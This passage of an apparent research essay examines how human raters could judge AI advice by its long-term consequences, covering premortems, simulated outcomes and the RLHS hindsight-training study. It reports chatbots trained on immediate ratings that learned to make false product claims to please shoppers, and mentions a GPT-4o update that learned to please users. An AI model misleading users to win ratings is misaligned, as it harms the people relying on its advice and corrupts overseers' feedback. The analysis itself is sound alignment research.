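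Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, help separate these two explanations. They asked 53 students to evaluate a plan for responding to a security breach at their university. Some imagined that the plan had completely failed, some that it had completely succeeded, and some did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more in the group that imagined failure than in the other two (*d* = 0.81, a large effect), and only that group differed from the control group. Since imagined success was just as certain as imagined failure, certainty alone can't explain the loss of confidence. In a second experiment with 43 students, confidence did not differ significantly between people who did a premortem alone and people who did it in a group. That is mildly encouraging for raters, who usually work alone, although the experiment was too small to rule out a difference.

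But lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident already. A 2016 experiment by Gallop and colleagues, which Collins also describes, comes closer to testing foresight. The researchers divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo, using either brainstorming or a premortem. Senior academics then scored the risks without knowing which method had produced them. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible. The scenario came from a real project, and these teams were also better at finding serious problems that the original planners had missed and that really happened. However, engineers judging a technical plan as a team have advantages over a lone rater reading about a stranger's career.

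EFCOG, a group of contractors who run US government energy sites, endorsed premortems after reviewing 39 of them held over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site. This review by practitioners is evidence that people can use the technique in ordinary work, though it is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment.

*Problems with Premortems* (2021), a poster by Gandhi, Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer, describes three studies and a pilot in which a total of 2,345 people predicted their own results in basketball and fantasy football forecasting, health goals or word puzzles. A premortem reduced their confidence, especially compared with imagining success, but did not make them more likely to do anything to improve their results. It also made them more likely to blame an imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck.

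When a user rates advice about her own life, the assistant is one of those outside things. She might blame it for a failure she would have caused herself, or she might blame the economy and overlook bad advice. A contractor has no stake in the café and less reason to make excuses. Asking about each reason in turn, and whether better advice would have changed it, may help with either problem, but the poster didn't test this.

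### Answering as the user some weeks later

A developer can also ask the rater to imagine being the user at a later date. In the café example, the prompt might be: "It is three months after this conversation, and you are the user. What did you do? What happened? What do you wish the assistant had told you? Now rate its response." The rater reads what is known about the user, writes a few sentences in the first person and gives a score.

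Although the rater writes in the past tense, the score is still a foresight rating because they have learned nothing about what happened. The question about missing advice may be more useful than the score. A rater who imagines standing in an empty café in February may realise that neither response mentioned rent. The developer could use that remark to improve either response, but couldn't tell what was wrong from a rating of two out of five.

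The date needs to be chosen carefully, because after a week the user may have done nothing but feel excited, and after three months she may not have opened the café yet. A rater could answer for several dates in turn. *A User's Guide to Debiasing* describes a related technique for forecasting prices, in which people estimate a range for one month ahead, then two, then three. This makes their three-month ranges wider and better calibrated, because three months seems further away once they have thought about the months in between. Raters may not see the same gain, because they would be describing the user's life rather than forecasting a price.

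There is little direct evidence for using this question to rate AI responses. Kumar and colleagues mention earlier work in which people talked with a simulated "future self" during an advice session, which can encourage reflection, but those people weren't judging the advice. A contractor has to imagine someone else's future, and may instead describe what they would have done themselves. For example, a contractor who hated office work will probably find it easy to write a happy ending for Response A.

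### Why a vivid outcome seems likely

Premortems and the later-self question both rely on imagination, which can distort estimates of probability. In a 1982 chapter, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described what they called the *simulation heuristic*. People often judge how likely an outcome is by running through the situation in their heads. The more easily they can imagine getting from the present to the outcome, the more likely it seems.

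Kahneman and Tversky illustrated the effects of mental simulation with two travellers who get stuck in the same traffic jam and reach the airport half an hour after their flights were due to leave. The first man's flight left on time, but the second man's was delayed and left only five minutes before he arrived. Of the people they asked, 96% thought the second man would be more upset, although both men had expected to miss their flights and both did. It is easier to imagine the second man arriving five minutes earlier than the first man arriving half an hour earlier. This example concerns disappointment, but how easily people can imagine an outcome can also influence how probable they think it is.

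In familiar situations, raters can reasonably judge how likely an outcome is by how easily they can imagine it. Most people can picture a user ignoring a long list of chores, and users often do. This works poorly when a rare outcome makes a good story. An owner closing her café in tears is easier to picture than one who earns slightly less than an office salary for eight years, but isn't necessarily more common.

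Adding detail can make a rater's prediction worse. A story in which the user finds premises, opens late and then runs out of money sounds more convincing than simply saying that the café fails. But every added event makes the whole story less likely. If each of the three events has a 70% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three is 0.7³, or about 34%.

A rater should therefore imagine the consequences before estimating how likely they are, and should be asked to consider other ways the same plan could go. A rater who struggles to think of a tenth way for the stall to fail may take the difficulty as a sign that it will succeed. Asking for only two or three ways avoids this and takes less time.

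### Letting a model list the consequences

Some consequences don't occur to the rater at all. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020) uses Arthur C. Clarke's phrase "failure of imagination" for visions of the future that are too simple, and applies it to developers trying to foresee the harms of their own systems. Those developers at least know their systems well. A contractor who has a few minutes to judge a response to a stranger's question is likely to miss more.

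A language model can supply a list instead. For Response A, it might list early success, slow growth, losing the savings, returning to office work and strain at home. The rater would then:

1. delete anything impossible for this user;
2. add at least one consequence that the list lacks;
3. estimate the chance of each, including "something else";
4. score how good or bad each would be.

This gives the same numbers as the step-by-step forecast, with less writing. As with a simulated outcome, the model that makes the list should get the user's situation and the action she might take, but not the wording of the response.

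The rater here sees several possible consequences and has to decide how much weight each deserves, whereas the evaluators in Liang and colleagues' work saw a single simulated outcome.

The main danger is that people overlook whatever a list leaves out. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence* describes a 1988 experiment by Dubé-Rioux and Russo with hospitality managers. The researchers removed six of the twelve possible causes from one branch of a diagram. The probability of those six should have moved to the category "all other", but very little of it did. The problem could be worse for AI ratings. When raters think up consequences by themselves, one may remember what another forgot, but if they all get lists from the same model, they may all miss the same consequence, and averaging their ratings won't correct for that.

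A longer list would leave out less, but raters would take longer to weigh it and might stop reading. *PreFlect* (2026), a method for AI agents that check their plans before acting, limits the model to two critical errors and tells it to ignore minor ones. A list for raters needs more than two items because it should also include good outcomes, but some limit seems sensible. Asking raters to suggest an item before they see the model's list could also preserve some independent thinking.

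Models can foresee some problems when prompted to look for them. *SIMMER* (2026) tested a prompt that makes a model run through structured checks before it writes a plan. Across 100 tasks with GPT-5.4, the prompt reduced failures by an average of 1.48 per plan, of which 0.58 were latent rather than immediate. Irreversible failures also fell by 0.18, from 0.55. The test used executable plans in a benchmark, with no human raters, and the model was improving its own work. The result is a reason to try such checklists, but it doesn't show that a model can predict what a person will do after reading advice, or that a rater would weigh the predictions well.

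### Who should make the forecast?

The user knows her own situation better than anyone else. She can say whether she would hand in her notice, what her family would think and how badly she would feel about losing £20,000. But she may not know how often small cafés close, and the response she is rating may be her only source. She may also overestimate how reliably she will carry out a plan. To forecast well, she needs facts about the subject from a source other than the assistant.

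A lay rater can bring common sense about how people react to advice, and may be less attached than the user to her dream of a café. The rater needs to know about the user's savings, dependants, experience and alternatives, and what she would probably do without advice. A short prompt rarely includes all this. Kumar and colleagues used Reddit partly because people who post there give strangers enough context to help them. When the context is missing, raters should be able to answer "can't tell" or make separate forecasts for different kinds of user. Otherwise they will have to make up the user's circumstances, as the InstructGPT contractors did.

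A domain expert knows more about what tends to follow from an action. Someone who has advised a hundred small businesses can judge the café's chances far better than the user or a typical contractor. But experts are expensive, and their experience covers only part of what users ask about. The word "expert" can also be used loosely. Kumar and colleagues recruited people who give advice in their work, including teachers, human-resources staff, fitness coaches and counsellors, and acknowledged that they might not technically be experts. A fitness coach has probably seen many people abandon a training plan, which helps in judging advice on self-discipline but much less in judging a lease. Even a real expert on cafés needs to know how much money this user has.

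Expertise doesn't settle how good or bad an outcome is for a particular person. People can agree on what will happen and still disagree about its value. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) found wide differences in value judgements among just 30 participants who reflected on an AI agent's behaviour.

The step-by-step forecast can be divided between the user and an expert. The user can estimate how likely she is to act and score the possible outcomes. An expert who has seen her circumstances, but not the response, can estimate the chance of each outcome if she does act. This is still a proposal, and it would take more organising than asking one person for everything, but each question would go to someone with a reason to know the answer. Dividing the work could also change the result. If the user has a partner with a good income, she might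 score the loss of her savings at −0.5 instead of −3. Response A would then score +0.45 and overtake B, even though the expert's estimate of the café's chances hadn't changed.

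## Does asking about the long term change the rating?

Suppose a rater prefers the warm reply that tells the café user to resign this month. The rater might switch to the market stall reply if the developer asks which one will help the user more in the long run. Two papers by overlapping teams come close to testing this. The long-term question changed which replies ranked highest in some of their experiments and made almost no difference in others, though it is harder to say why.

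### Two rankings of the same replies

For the main experiment in *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar and colleagues recruited 161 people who give advice in their work, most of them with a university degree. Each read two Reddit posts about self-discipline, from a pool of 50. Every post came with four replies in random order: the top-scoring Reddit comment, another highly rated comment, and one reply each from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The raters didn't know who or what had written each reply.

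Raters first ranked the responses by "which response is the most effective overall". They then ranked them by each response's "longer-term impact on the person seeking help". The instructions for this second ranking were to imagine the person following the advice "consistently over the next few months" and to consider "feasibility, motivation/adherence, and sustained benefits to well-being or discipline".

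The first question was already partly about consequences, because advice on self-discipline is effective only if the person becomes more disciplined. The experiment therefore compares a vague forecast with a more specific one. Raters could also reasonably have read the long-term instructions in two ways. They could imagine that the person follows the advice, which leaves no reason to mark it down for being hard to follow, or they could allow for the chance that the person doesn't, since the instructions also mention adherence. In the café example, the market stall is worth +1.1 if the user tries it, but only +0.33 after allowing for the chance that she won't.

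Both AI models ranked above both Reddit comments overall, and their lead grew in the long-term ranking. Raters ranked GPT-4o and GPT-5 about equally overall (*t* = −0.46) but leaned towards GPT-4o for the long term (*t* = 1.78). Neither difference is statistically significant, which requires a *t* of about 1.97.

These two tests don't show whether the raters' preference changed between the questions. A rough calculation can help, if both figures measure GPT-4o's lead and that lead varied equally between raters on both rankings:

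$$t_{\text{change}} \approx \frac{1.78 - (-0.46)}{\sqrt{2 - 2\rho}}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between a rater's preference for GPT-4o on the first ranking and on the second. *t* is 1.58 if ρ is zero and passes 1.97 if ρ is above about 0.36. A correlation that high seems plausible, since raters ranked the same replies twice in one sitting. The change may therefore be real, but Kumar and colleagues don't report this test. They also don't report a rank correlation or how many raters kept the same order, so we can't tell how closely individual raters' two rankings agreed.

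In a second experiment, 49 raters compared edited replies to 25 of the posts. To make these replies, an AI model edited the top Reddit comment or GPT-4o's reply, either freely or following suggestions from raters in the first experiment.

| Place | Overall ranking | Long-term ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reddit comment, free edit | GPT-4o reply, free edit |
| 2 | GPT-4o reply, free edit | GPT-4o reply, guided edit |
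| 3 | GPT-4o reply, guided edit | Reddit comment, free edit |
| 4 | Reddit comment, guided edit | Reddit comment, guided edit |

The freely edited Reddit comments fell from first place to third. This is the clearest reversal in the paper, but it comes from only 98 pairs of rankings, and Kumar and colleagues don't report a significance test for it.

Neither experiment measured real outcomes, such as whether the people who wrote the posts became more disciplined. The long-term ranking may therefore have been a better or worse guide to those outcomes than the overall ranking.

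### Comfort now or progress later

Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, drew a sharper contrast. Their raters, who said they had experience of giving advice, ranked replies once by what the person would "most want to receive right now", with an emphasis on comfort and emotional relief, and once by what would help the person make progress, even if it was less comforting. Both rankings are predictions rather than records of which reply the rater preferred. The first is about how the person will react to the reply, and the second is about what it will do for them later.

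In the first of two experiments, in which 178 raters compared six sources of advice, asking about longer-term help instead of immediate preference made very little difference. The standard model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, won 65.4% of its comparisons on immediate preference and 66.7% on longer-term help. Three models trained to imitate human advice did worse on both, at 32–37% and 34–38%.

The second experiment, with 159 other raters, included a model that had learned to vary how much it comforted or challenged people. Raters placed it above the standard model 49.5% of the time on immediate preference and 56.3% on longer-term help. Each rater judged four situations, so the difference of 6.8 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 11.0) is a net change of about 43 rankings out of 636.

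The same raters thought this model's replies were slightly more likely to do harm, by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale. That could be a sensible forecast, since bold advice can have better results on average but worse results when it goes wrong. But the raters may instead have answered each question separately, without combining their answers into one view of what would happen.

Average ratings can also stay the same when many raters change their minds. If a fifth of raters move reply A above reply B and another fifth do the opposite, 40% have changed their minds but the averages are the same. Some of them would have done so even if asked the same question again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of responses again three days later. They chose the same response 73.9% of the time if they had first called it "much" better, but only 58.6% of the time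 if they had called it "slightly" better. People would probably be more consistent over a few minutes, but a study of long-term questions still needs to measure how often raters change their answers when the question stays the same.

### Judgements that people form while answering

Raters may change their answers because they had no settled opinion. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether RLHF data reflects genuine preferences, draws on research into *constructed preferences*, which are judgements people put together while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, people choose differently when they read about a "90% survival rate" than a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing. The paper separates these judgements from *non-attitudes*, which are answers from people who have no opinion but feel they should give one.

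Ghafouri and colleagues examined existing ratings of AI responses and found that people sometimes scored the same response differently on different occasions. One person gave a reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These examples come from 44 cases that the researchers selected because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so they don't show how common the problem is.

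A separate dataset, in which people rated how harmful prompts were, gives a better idea of how consistent raters are. When the same person rated two prompts that meant the same thing, the scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of cases. This figure is based on only three pairs of prompts, and the researchers decided which prompts were equivalent. Leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. It is still unknown whether leaving them out leads to a better-trained model.

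These people weren't forecasting, but the same thing could easily happen with a question about the future. Most raters have never wondered how strangers do after opening a café, so they have no long-term preference to report until the developer asks for one. The words "long term" may then make them think of savings and pensions more readily than the pleasure of leaving a dull job. Their judgement can still be useful, because savings do matter, and Ghafouri and colleagues treat constructed preferences as a weak signal rather than pure noise. But a developer should check that raters give much the same answer when the question says "in twelve months" instead of "a year from now", or when they are asked again a week later.

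Raters can each answer consistently and still understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another, and that each may apply their own meaning reliably. Similarly, "long-term benefit" could mean income to one rater and self-respect to another, and asking them again would not reveal the difference.

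### Why might the ranking change?

Three explanations fit the results of both papers. The most hopeful, and the one a developer wants, is that raters made a forecast: they pictured the person a few months later, noticed something they had missed and changed their ranking.

One possible explanation is that the raters took a hint from the wording. In *When AI Gives Advice*, they had just ranked four replies when a new instruction began "Now, think", which could suggest that the researchers expected a different answer. The long-term question came after the overall one, and Kumar and colleagues describe no group that answered in the opposite order. They acknowledge that raters may have guessed what the study was about or let one judgement influence the next. The hint was stronger in the persona study, where the longer-term question included instructions on what to value and a warning that the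 best reply might be less comforting.

The persona study's first experiment doesn't fit the simplest version of this explanation, that raters asked about the longer term just look for tough replies. The imitation models challenged people much more often than the standard model did, yet raters placed them above it about as often on longer-term help (25–26% of the time) as on immediate preference (23–25%). But many of the imitation models' replies were poor as well as tough, and raters may have been looking for replies that were both challenging and sensible.

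The other explanation is that raters thought for longer. A second ranking makes people reread the replies, and they may notice a mistake or a good suggestion whatever the question is. Kumar and colleagues wrote the long-term question to encourage both reflection and thinking ahead, so their results can't separate the two effects.

Blair and colleagues show that reflection can make a difference without any forecast. In their main experiment, 21 people watched an AI agent pick apples in a simple grid world and explained whether its behaviour was respectful. The researchers then used a language model to guess which features of the behaviour mattered to each person and to suggest others they might have overlooked. Each person replied to these suggestions and could revise their earlier answers. Next, they received a question about the example that was hardest for the system to classify. Finally,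 a language model predicted from the whole conversation how that person would judge new examples.

The researchers compared this with a system that chose its examples the same way and collected explanations, but had no reflective conversation. The predictions matched people's own labels 68% of the time with reflection and 59% without it (*p* = .002, using a measure that corrects for uneven numbers of each label). In a second experiment, nine people judged what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas. Accuracy was 65% with reflection and 53% without it (*p* = .05), although a small neural network trained on 30 of each person's labels reached 79%.

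The conversations averaged about 16 minutes in the first experiment and 18 in the second, far longer than most rating tasks allow. The gain may have occurred because talking clarified what people valued, or simply because it gave the language model more information. People also labelled the test examples after the conversation, so the model's suggestions may have influenced the labels it was then supposed to predict.

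The participants had little to forecast in either task, because they could see everything the agent did in the orchard and the dilemmas showed who might be harmed. The experiments are therefore evidence that reflection can help a system learn what someone values. But someone rating advice about a café could reflect at length on how much they value security over independence and still not know whether the café will survive.

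### Why might the ranking stay the same?

If the two rankings agree, raters may have already considered long-term effects in the first one. This is especially likely when the first question asks which reply is most "effective", but it could also happen when the question only asks which reply they prefer, since raters can predict a reply's effects without being asked to.

Alternatively, raters may have ignored the new instruction. Raters who have just dragged four replies into order can save effort by repeating that order. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) offers some evidence that raters can answer two questions separately. It asked 100 people which of two answers seemed more human-written and which they would rather like or endorse. AI-generated answers seemed less human in 93.3% of comparisons but were chosen in 60.4% of the preference judgements. However, raters can look for signs of human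 writing in the text, but they have to work out future benefits for themselves, and when that is difficult they may fall back on their first impression.

Raters may also respond to the same superficial feature, such as length, under both questions. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length was more strongly associated with ratings than any other feature. A one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with ratings 5.56 points higher, compared with 3.69 for relevance to the prompt. This doesn't prove that length caused the higher ratings. But if raters favour long replies under both questions, their rankings will agree even if they haven't thought about the future.

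We learn little from agreement when one reply is simply bad. In one test of the persona models, a man described taking fatty food away from his wife, whose gallbladder had been removed. An imitation model replied, "You need to work on your attitude." A rater can see without forecasting that this won't help today or next year. A useful test needs pairs in which the more pleasant reply is likely to have worse results.

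### An experiment that could tell them apart

A better experiment would first ask raters for an overall ranking. The software would then hide that ranking, shuffle the replies and randomly assign each rater one of several second tasks. A separate group would answer only the long-term question, to show whether the first ranking had influenced the second. For each explanation, the table gives the expected result if no other explanation applied.

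| Second task | Raters forecast | Raters took a hint | Raters thought longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the replies' clarity and tone for two minutes, then rank them overall again | Little change | Little change | As much change as after the long-term question |
| Rank them by benefit over the next week | The reply with the better results after a week rises | The reply that sounds more comforting rises | Same order as after the long-term question |
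| Rank them by long-term benefit after reading a fact that makes the cautious plan worse | The bolder reply rises | The cautious reply stays ahead | The bolder reply rises, and does so equally if the question is about overall quality |

The new fact is the most useful part of the design. In the café example, raters could learn that the user's office will close next month, the local market has no free stalls, and an aunt has offered her a profitable café rent-free. The replies would stay the same. A rater who chooses whatever sounds prudent will still prefer the market stall, but one who considers consequences should now prefer the café.

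The same fact can help explain why the rankings for overall quality and long-term benefit agree. If raters already consider the future when they judge overall quality, the fact should change both rankings. If it changes neither, they probably aren't considering consequences under either question. The researchers could also include an easy test case, such as a cheerful reply that recommends an expensive payday loan for a holiday. Raters who rank that reply first for long-term benefit probably haven't followed the instruction.

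Such an experiment would need more people than either paper had. Suppose rankings vary as much as they did in the second persona experiment, and the long-term question again moves them by 6.8 points. If repeating the overall question didn't move them at all, researchers would need about 240 raters in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If repeating it moved them half as much as the long-term question did, they would need about 970 in each group.

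## What changes when raters see a simulated outcome?

In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), Liang and colleagues showed the evaluator a simulated outcome and left the question unchanged. The simulated outcome gives the evaluator new information, which rewording the question would not.

### How a purchase becomes a training example

In the main experiments, a shopper needs a product with one particular feature and consults the chatbots of two online stores. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, plays the shopper. The chatbots are much smaller models, either Llama-2-7B or Llama-3-8B. Each training example takes five steps:

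1. The shopper talks to both chatbots, which can see product details that the shopper can't.
2. The shopper chooses option A, B or C, or buys nothing. The model playing the shopper first reasons in writing, and the software then takes the answer to which it gives the highest probability.
3. The world model generates the outcome, such as the arrival of a television that turns out to have 4K resolution.
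4. The shopper looks back over the conversations and outcomes and says which store's service was more satisfactory.
5. Training makes the chatbot more likely to respond as the preferred store's chatbot did.

For comparison, Liang and colleagues trained other chatbots on immediate feedback, which the shopper gives without seeing an outcome. They call this RLHF, although an AI model gave the feedback in both cases.

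The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each chatbot model, using 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation, and wrote another 1,200 scenarios for testing. Generating the comparisons took more than two days, and running the larger model required four graphics processors. Collecting real outcomes from thousands of television buyers would take far longer.

Every product has eight features, and its description can list each one as present, absent or unspecified, which gives 3⁸, or 6,561, possible descriptions. The unspecified features are a useful test of honesty because a chatbot could claim that a television has 8K to get a high rating, instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

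### What counts as a good purchase?

True utility, the score mentioned earlier, is −1 for an unsuitable purchase and 0 for no purchase. A suitable product scores 1 if the shopper doesn't mind about the price. If the shopper wants the cheapest suitable product, the score is

$$U = \frac{\text{price of the cheapest suitable product}}{\text{price paid}}$$

In one of their examples, a shopper needs an 8K television and wants to pay as little as possible.

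| Choice | Price | Resolution in the chatbot's table | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | 8K | 1,438/1,860 ≈ 0.77 |
| B | $1,010 | Not specified | −1 if it lacks 8K |
| C | $1,438 | 8K | 1 |
| Nothing | – | – | 0 |

A chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the shopper that options A and C had 8K resolution, then recommended B as the cheapest because it "still" had 8K. The shopper bought B. A chatbot trained with hindsight correctly recommended C.

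The evaluator learns more or less from the outcome depending on the version of the method. With *partial hindsight*, a shopper who buys A learns only that A has 8K, and will probably be pleased. With *oracle hindsight*, the shopper sees full information about all three televisions and discovers that C would have saved them $422. Partial hindsight is closer to real life, since people rarely investigate products they didn't buy.

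The score is deliberately simple. It doesn't measure how pleasant the conversation was, and a shopper who leaves without a television gets 0 even when C would have suited them perfectly.

### Ratings and utility after training

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task. Ratings run from −1 to 1, so 0 means three stars out of five. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains the chatbot against a reward model, as InstructGPT's developers did. DPO (direct preference optimization) and its variant SimPO train it directly on the comparisons.

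| Training method | Feedback | Rating | True utility | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 | 1.68 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight, chatbot's own world model | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| PPO | Oracle hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 | 1.46 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| DPO | Oracle hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
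| SimPO | Immediate | 0.94 | −0.49 | 1.43 |
| SimPO | Partial hindsight | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

After PPO training on immediate feedback, the chatbot's average rating was equivalent to 4.94 stars out of five. But its average utility was −0.71, and since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71% of the simulated shoppers bought something unsuitable. Training on partial hindsight lowered the average rating to about 3.8 stars but made the average purchase worth more than buying nothing, so a company choosing by ratings alone would have released the chatbot that served shoppers worse.

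Immediate feedback did the most harm with PPO, and Liang and colleagues found that the difference from DPO was statistically significant. A plausible reason is that DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons, while PPO keeps scoring new responses during training, which gives the chatbot more chances to learn what the reward model overvalues.

Oracle hindsight raised utility by only 0.05 or 0.06 over partial hindsight. This small difference shows only that learning about the other products added little, because partial hindsight already reveals the hidden fact that matters most, whether the product has the required feature. Liang and colleagues were therefore wrong to infer from it, in the first version of their paper, that the main problem was people's poor predictions and not their limited view of the facts.

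It is also unclear how much simulation took place. The first version says the system gave the shopper "ground truth information about the outcome". A later version gives the same utility figures for partial hindsight but says Llama-3.1-70B generated the outcomes as a world model. Both descriptions could be accurate if the world model had the product table in its prompt. But then the model mostly had to look up a feature, and we could learn little from the 0.18 about outcomes that nobody can look up. The run with the chatbot's own, weaker world model is better evidence that the method can work even when the simulation contains mistakes.

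### Beyond the shopping task

The version that Liang and colleagues published in 2026 adds advice on restaurants and online courses, and reports that RLHS substantially improved on RLHF in all three tasks. The new tasks broaden the range of topics but have much the same structure as the shopping task. A restaurant has eight features, such as whether the pasta is fresh, and a course has eight, such as whether it includes a certificate. A table of these features is still enough to check whether an option meets the user's requirement.

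Liang and colleagues also gave the trained models standard tests of truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that tend to draw out common misconceptions, RLHS improved on the original models and RLHF made them worse, although the training had been only about shopping. HaluEval asks a model to recognise made-up information. Llama-3-8B's accuracy changed as follows:

| Task | Original model | After RLHF | After RLHS |
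|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Dialogue | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Summaries | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

The two trained models differ in answering questions and in summaries mostly because immediate feedback made one of them worse. RLHS raised the original model's accuracy by only one to four percentage points. The model rewarded for misleading shoppers also became worse at spotting false statements elsewhere.

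### What real shoppers did

The training used simulated shoppers, so Liang and colleagues tested the chatbots on 200 people recruited online. They chose ten scenarios from the test set. For each scenario, ten people used a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and ten used one trained with partial hindsight.

The researchers gave each participant a requirement, such as 8K resolution. Participants could ask about the feature or the price and received replies the chatbot had generated in advance. They then decided whether to buy and rated the service from one to five. Buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, while non-buyers learned nothing new. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers calculated the regret rate from these last choices.

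| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People rated the two chatbots almost identically right after the conversation. Once they knew the outcome, their average rating of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback fell by more than a point, while their rating of the one trained with hindsight barely changed. Across the ten scenarios, training with hindsight reduced the rate of false claims from 80% to 0%.

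Liang and colleagues report only averages and standard deviations for utility, but these are enough to roughly estimate the share of people who bought something. If every score was −1, 0 or 1, that share equals the average squared score, which is the square of the standard deviation plus the square of the average. This gives 0.87² + 0.16², or about 0.78, for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and 0.60² + 0.43², or about 0.54, for the other chatbot.

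| Estimated share of participants | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Bought something suitable | 31% | 49% |
| Bought something unsuitable | 47% | 6% |
| Bought nothing | 22% | 45% |

These estimates suggest that about 70% of the improvement came from avoiding bad purchases and the rest from making more good ones. They would shift slightly if some people bought a suitable product but paid more than they needed to. The average fall in ratings understates buyers' disappointment because it includes people who bought nothing. If those people left their ratings unchanged, the ratings of people who bought on the advice of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback must have fallen by about 1.4 points on average.

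Liang and colleagues also tested whether immediate ratings correlated better with utility after hindsight training. The correlation was significant for the chatbot trained with hindsight (*p* = 0.0005) but not for the other chatbot (*p* = 0.47). They call the significant correlation "strong" but don't give its size. If they calculated it across 100 participants, a *p* of 0.0005 implies a correlation of about 0.34, which is only moderate. If they used the averages of the ten scenarios, it would be about 0.9. Either way, immediate ratings may be more trustworthy when the chatbot tells the truth, which makes sense because the shopper then has better information.

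### How far can we trust the human study?

The utility result is the most convincing part of the study. The researchers assigned people to chatbots at random, and people decided what to buy before they learned the outcome, so the second rating could not have affected their choices.

But the statistical tests probably make the evidence look stronger than it is. The reported *p* of 4 × 10⁻⁸ for utility matches a test that treats all 200 people as independent. Within each scenario, though, the ten people in a group chose from the same prepared replies, so one bad reply could mislead all of them. This makes the study closer to comparing ten conversations per chatbot than a hundred. The difference in false claims is still convincing when counted by scenario. If 80% means eight scenarios out of ten, a gap of eight to none would arise by chance less than once in a thousand studies.

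The hindsight ratings are harder to interpret because the same people rated the responses before and after seeing the outcome. Someone who gives four stars, learns that the television lacks 8K and is then asked to rate again can easily guess that the researchers expect a lower score. A separate group that rated only once, after seeing the outcome, would have avoided this problem. Knowing the outcome can also bias a judgement even when the advice was sensible. That was less of a problem here because a missing feature usually meant the chatbot had said something false.

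The "hindsight" in this study came within minutes. The median participant finished in just under five minutes, was paid $1.10, and never owned the television or spent their own money on it. The outcome they saw was one line from a product table. The study is therefore evidence of how people react to learning that advice was wrong, but much weaker evidence of how they would feel after living with the consequences.

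### Does the simulated shopper judge as people do?

Almost all the training feedback came from Llama-3.1-70B, so Liang and colleagues checked its choices against people's. For each of ten scenarios from the training set, 30 people talked to both stores' chatbots, decided what to buy and chose the better store. The model chose the same store as the majority in all ten scenarios, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time.

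This is reassuring, but ten scenarios is a small sample. A model that agreed with the majority in 75% of all scenarios would still match all ten about 6% of the time. A majority can also hide a lot of disagreement, since 16 out of 30 people are enough to form one. The description of the check doesn't mention showing anyone an outcome, so the check seems to have tested the model's immediate preferences rather than the hindsight judgements that RLHS depends on.

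The model also judges everyone's satisfaction by one standard. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that users can value the same outcome differently, and suggest personalised simulations as future work. A single standard would matter a great deal for someone deciding whether to open a café, but hardly at all for a shopper with one fixed requirement.

### Two comparisons that are missing

None of these experiments asked anyone for an explicit forecast. They compare hindsight ratings with immediate ratings and leave foresight ratings out.

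The RLHS experiments also don't include an evaluator who sees the product table but no outcome. If training on that evaluator's feedback worked as well as RLHS, the benefit would come from checking facts, and simulating consequences would be unnecessary for this kind of task. The instructions for the satisfaction ratings also suggest that checking facts matters. They list "misleading or incorrect information" among the reasons for giving one star, and a shopper can't apply that rule without discovering the mistake.

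Liang and colleagues suggest using RLHS for programming, where the same issue arises. Suppose a user asks for code that fits a curve to some data. One program produces a curve that passes exactly through every point, while another's misses a few. A rater may prefer the perfect fit without realising that it will predict new data badly. Running both programs on new data would reveal this, and because that is an actual test rather than a simulation, there is little need to trust a world model.

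No other team appears to have published a replication of RLHS. The chatbots had seven or eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The GPT-4o update showed that a much larger assistant can also learn to please its users, but nobody has shown that simulated hindsight would have prevented that behavior.

### What partial hindsight still rewards

In the earlier dishwasher example, the chatbot trained with partial hindsight left out a cheaper model that would have suited the shopper, but the chatbot trained on immediate feedback did worse. It claimed that a $584 dishwasher had adjustable racks when its table didn't specify, and the shopper bought that one.

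Training on hindsight feedback taught the chatbot not to make false claims about the product someone buys, but gave it no reason to mention the alternatives. The shopper who bought the more expensive dishwasher said they would have liked a lower price but had no information about the other two options.

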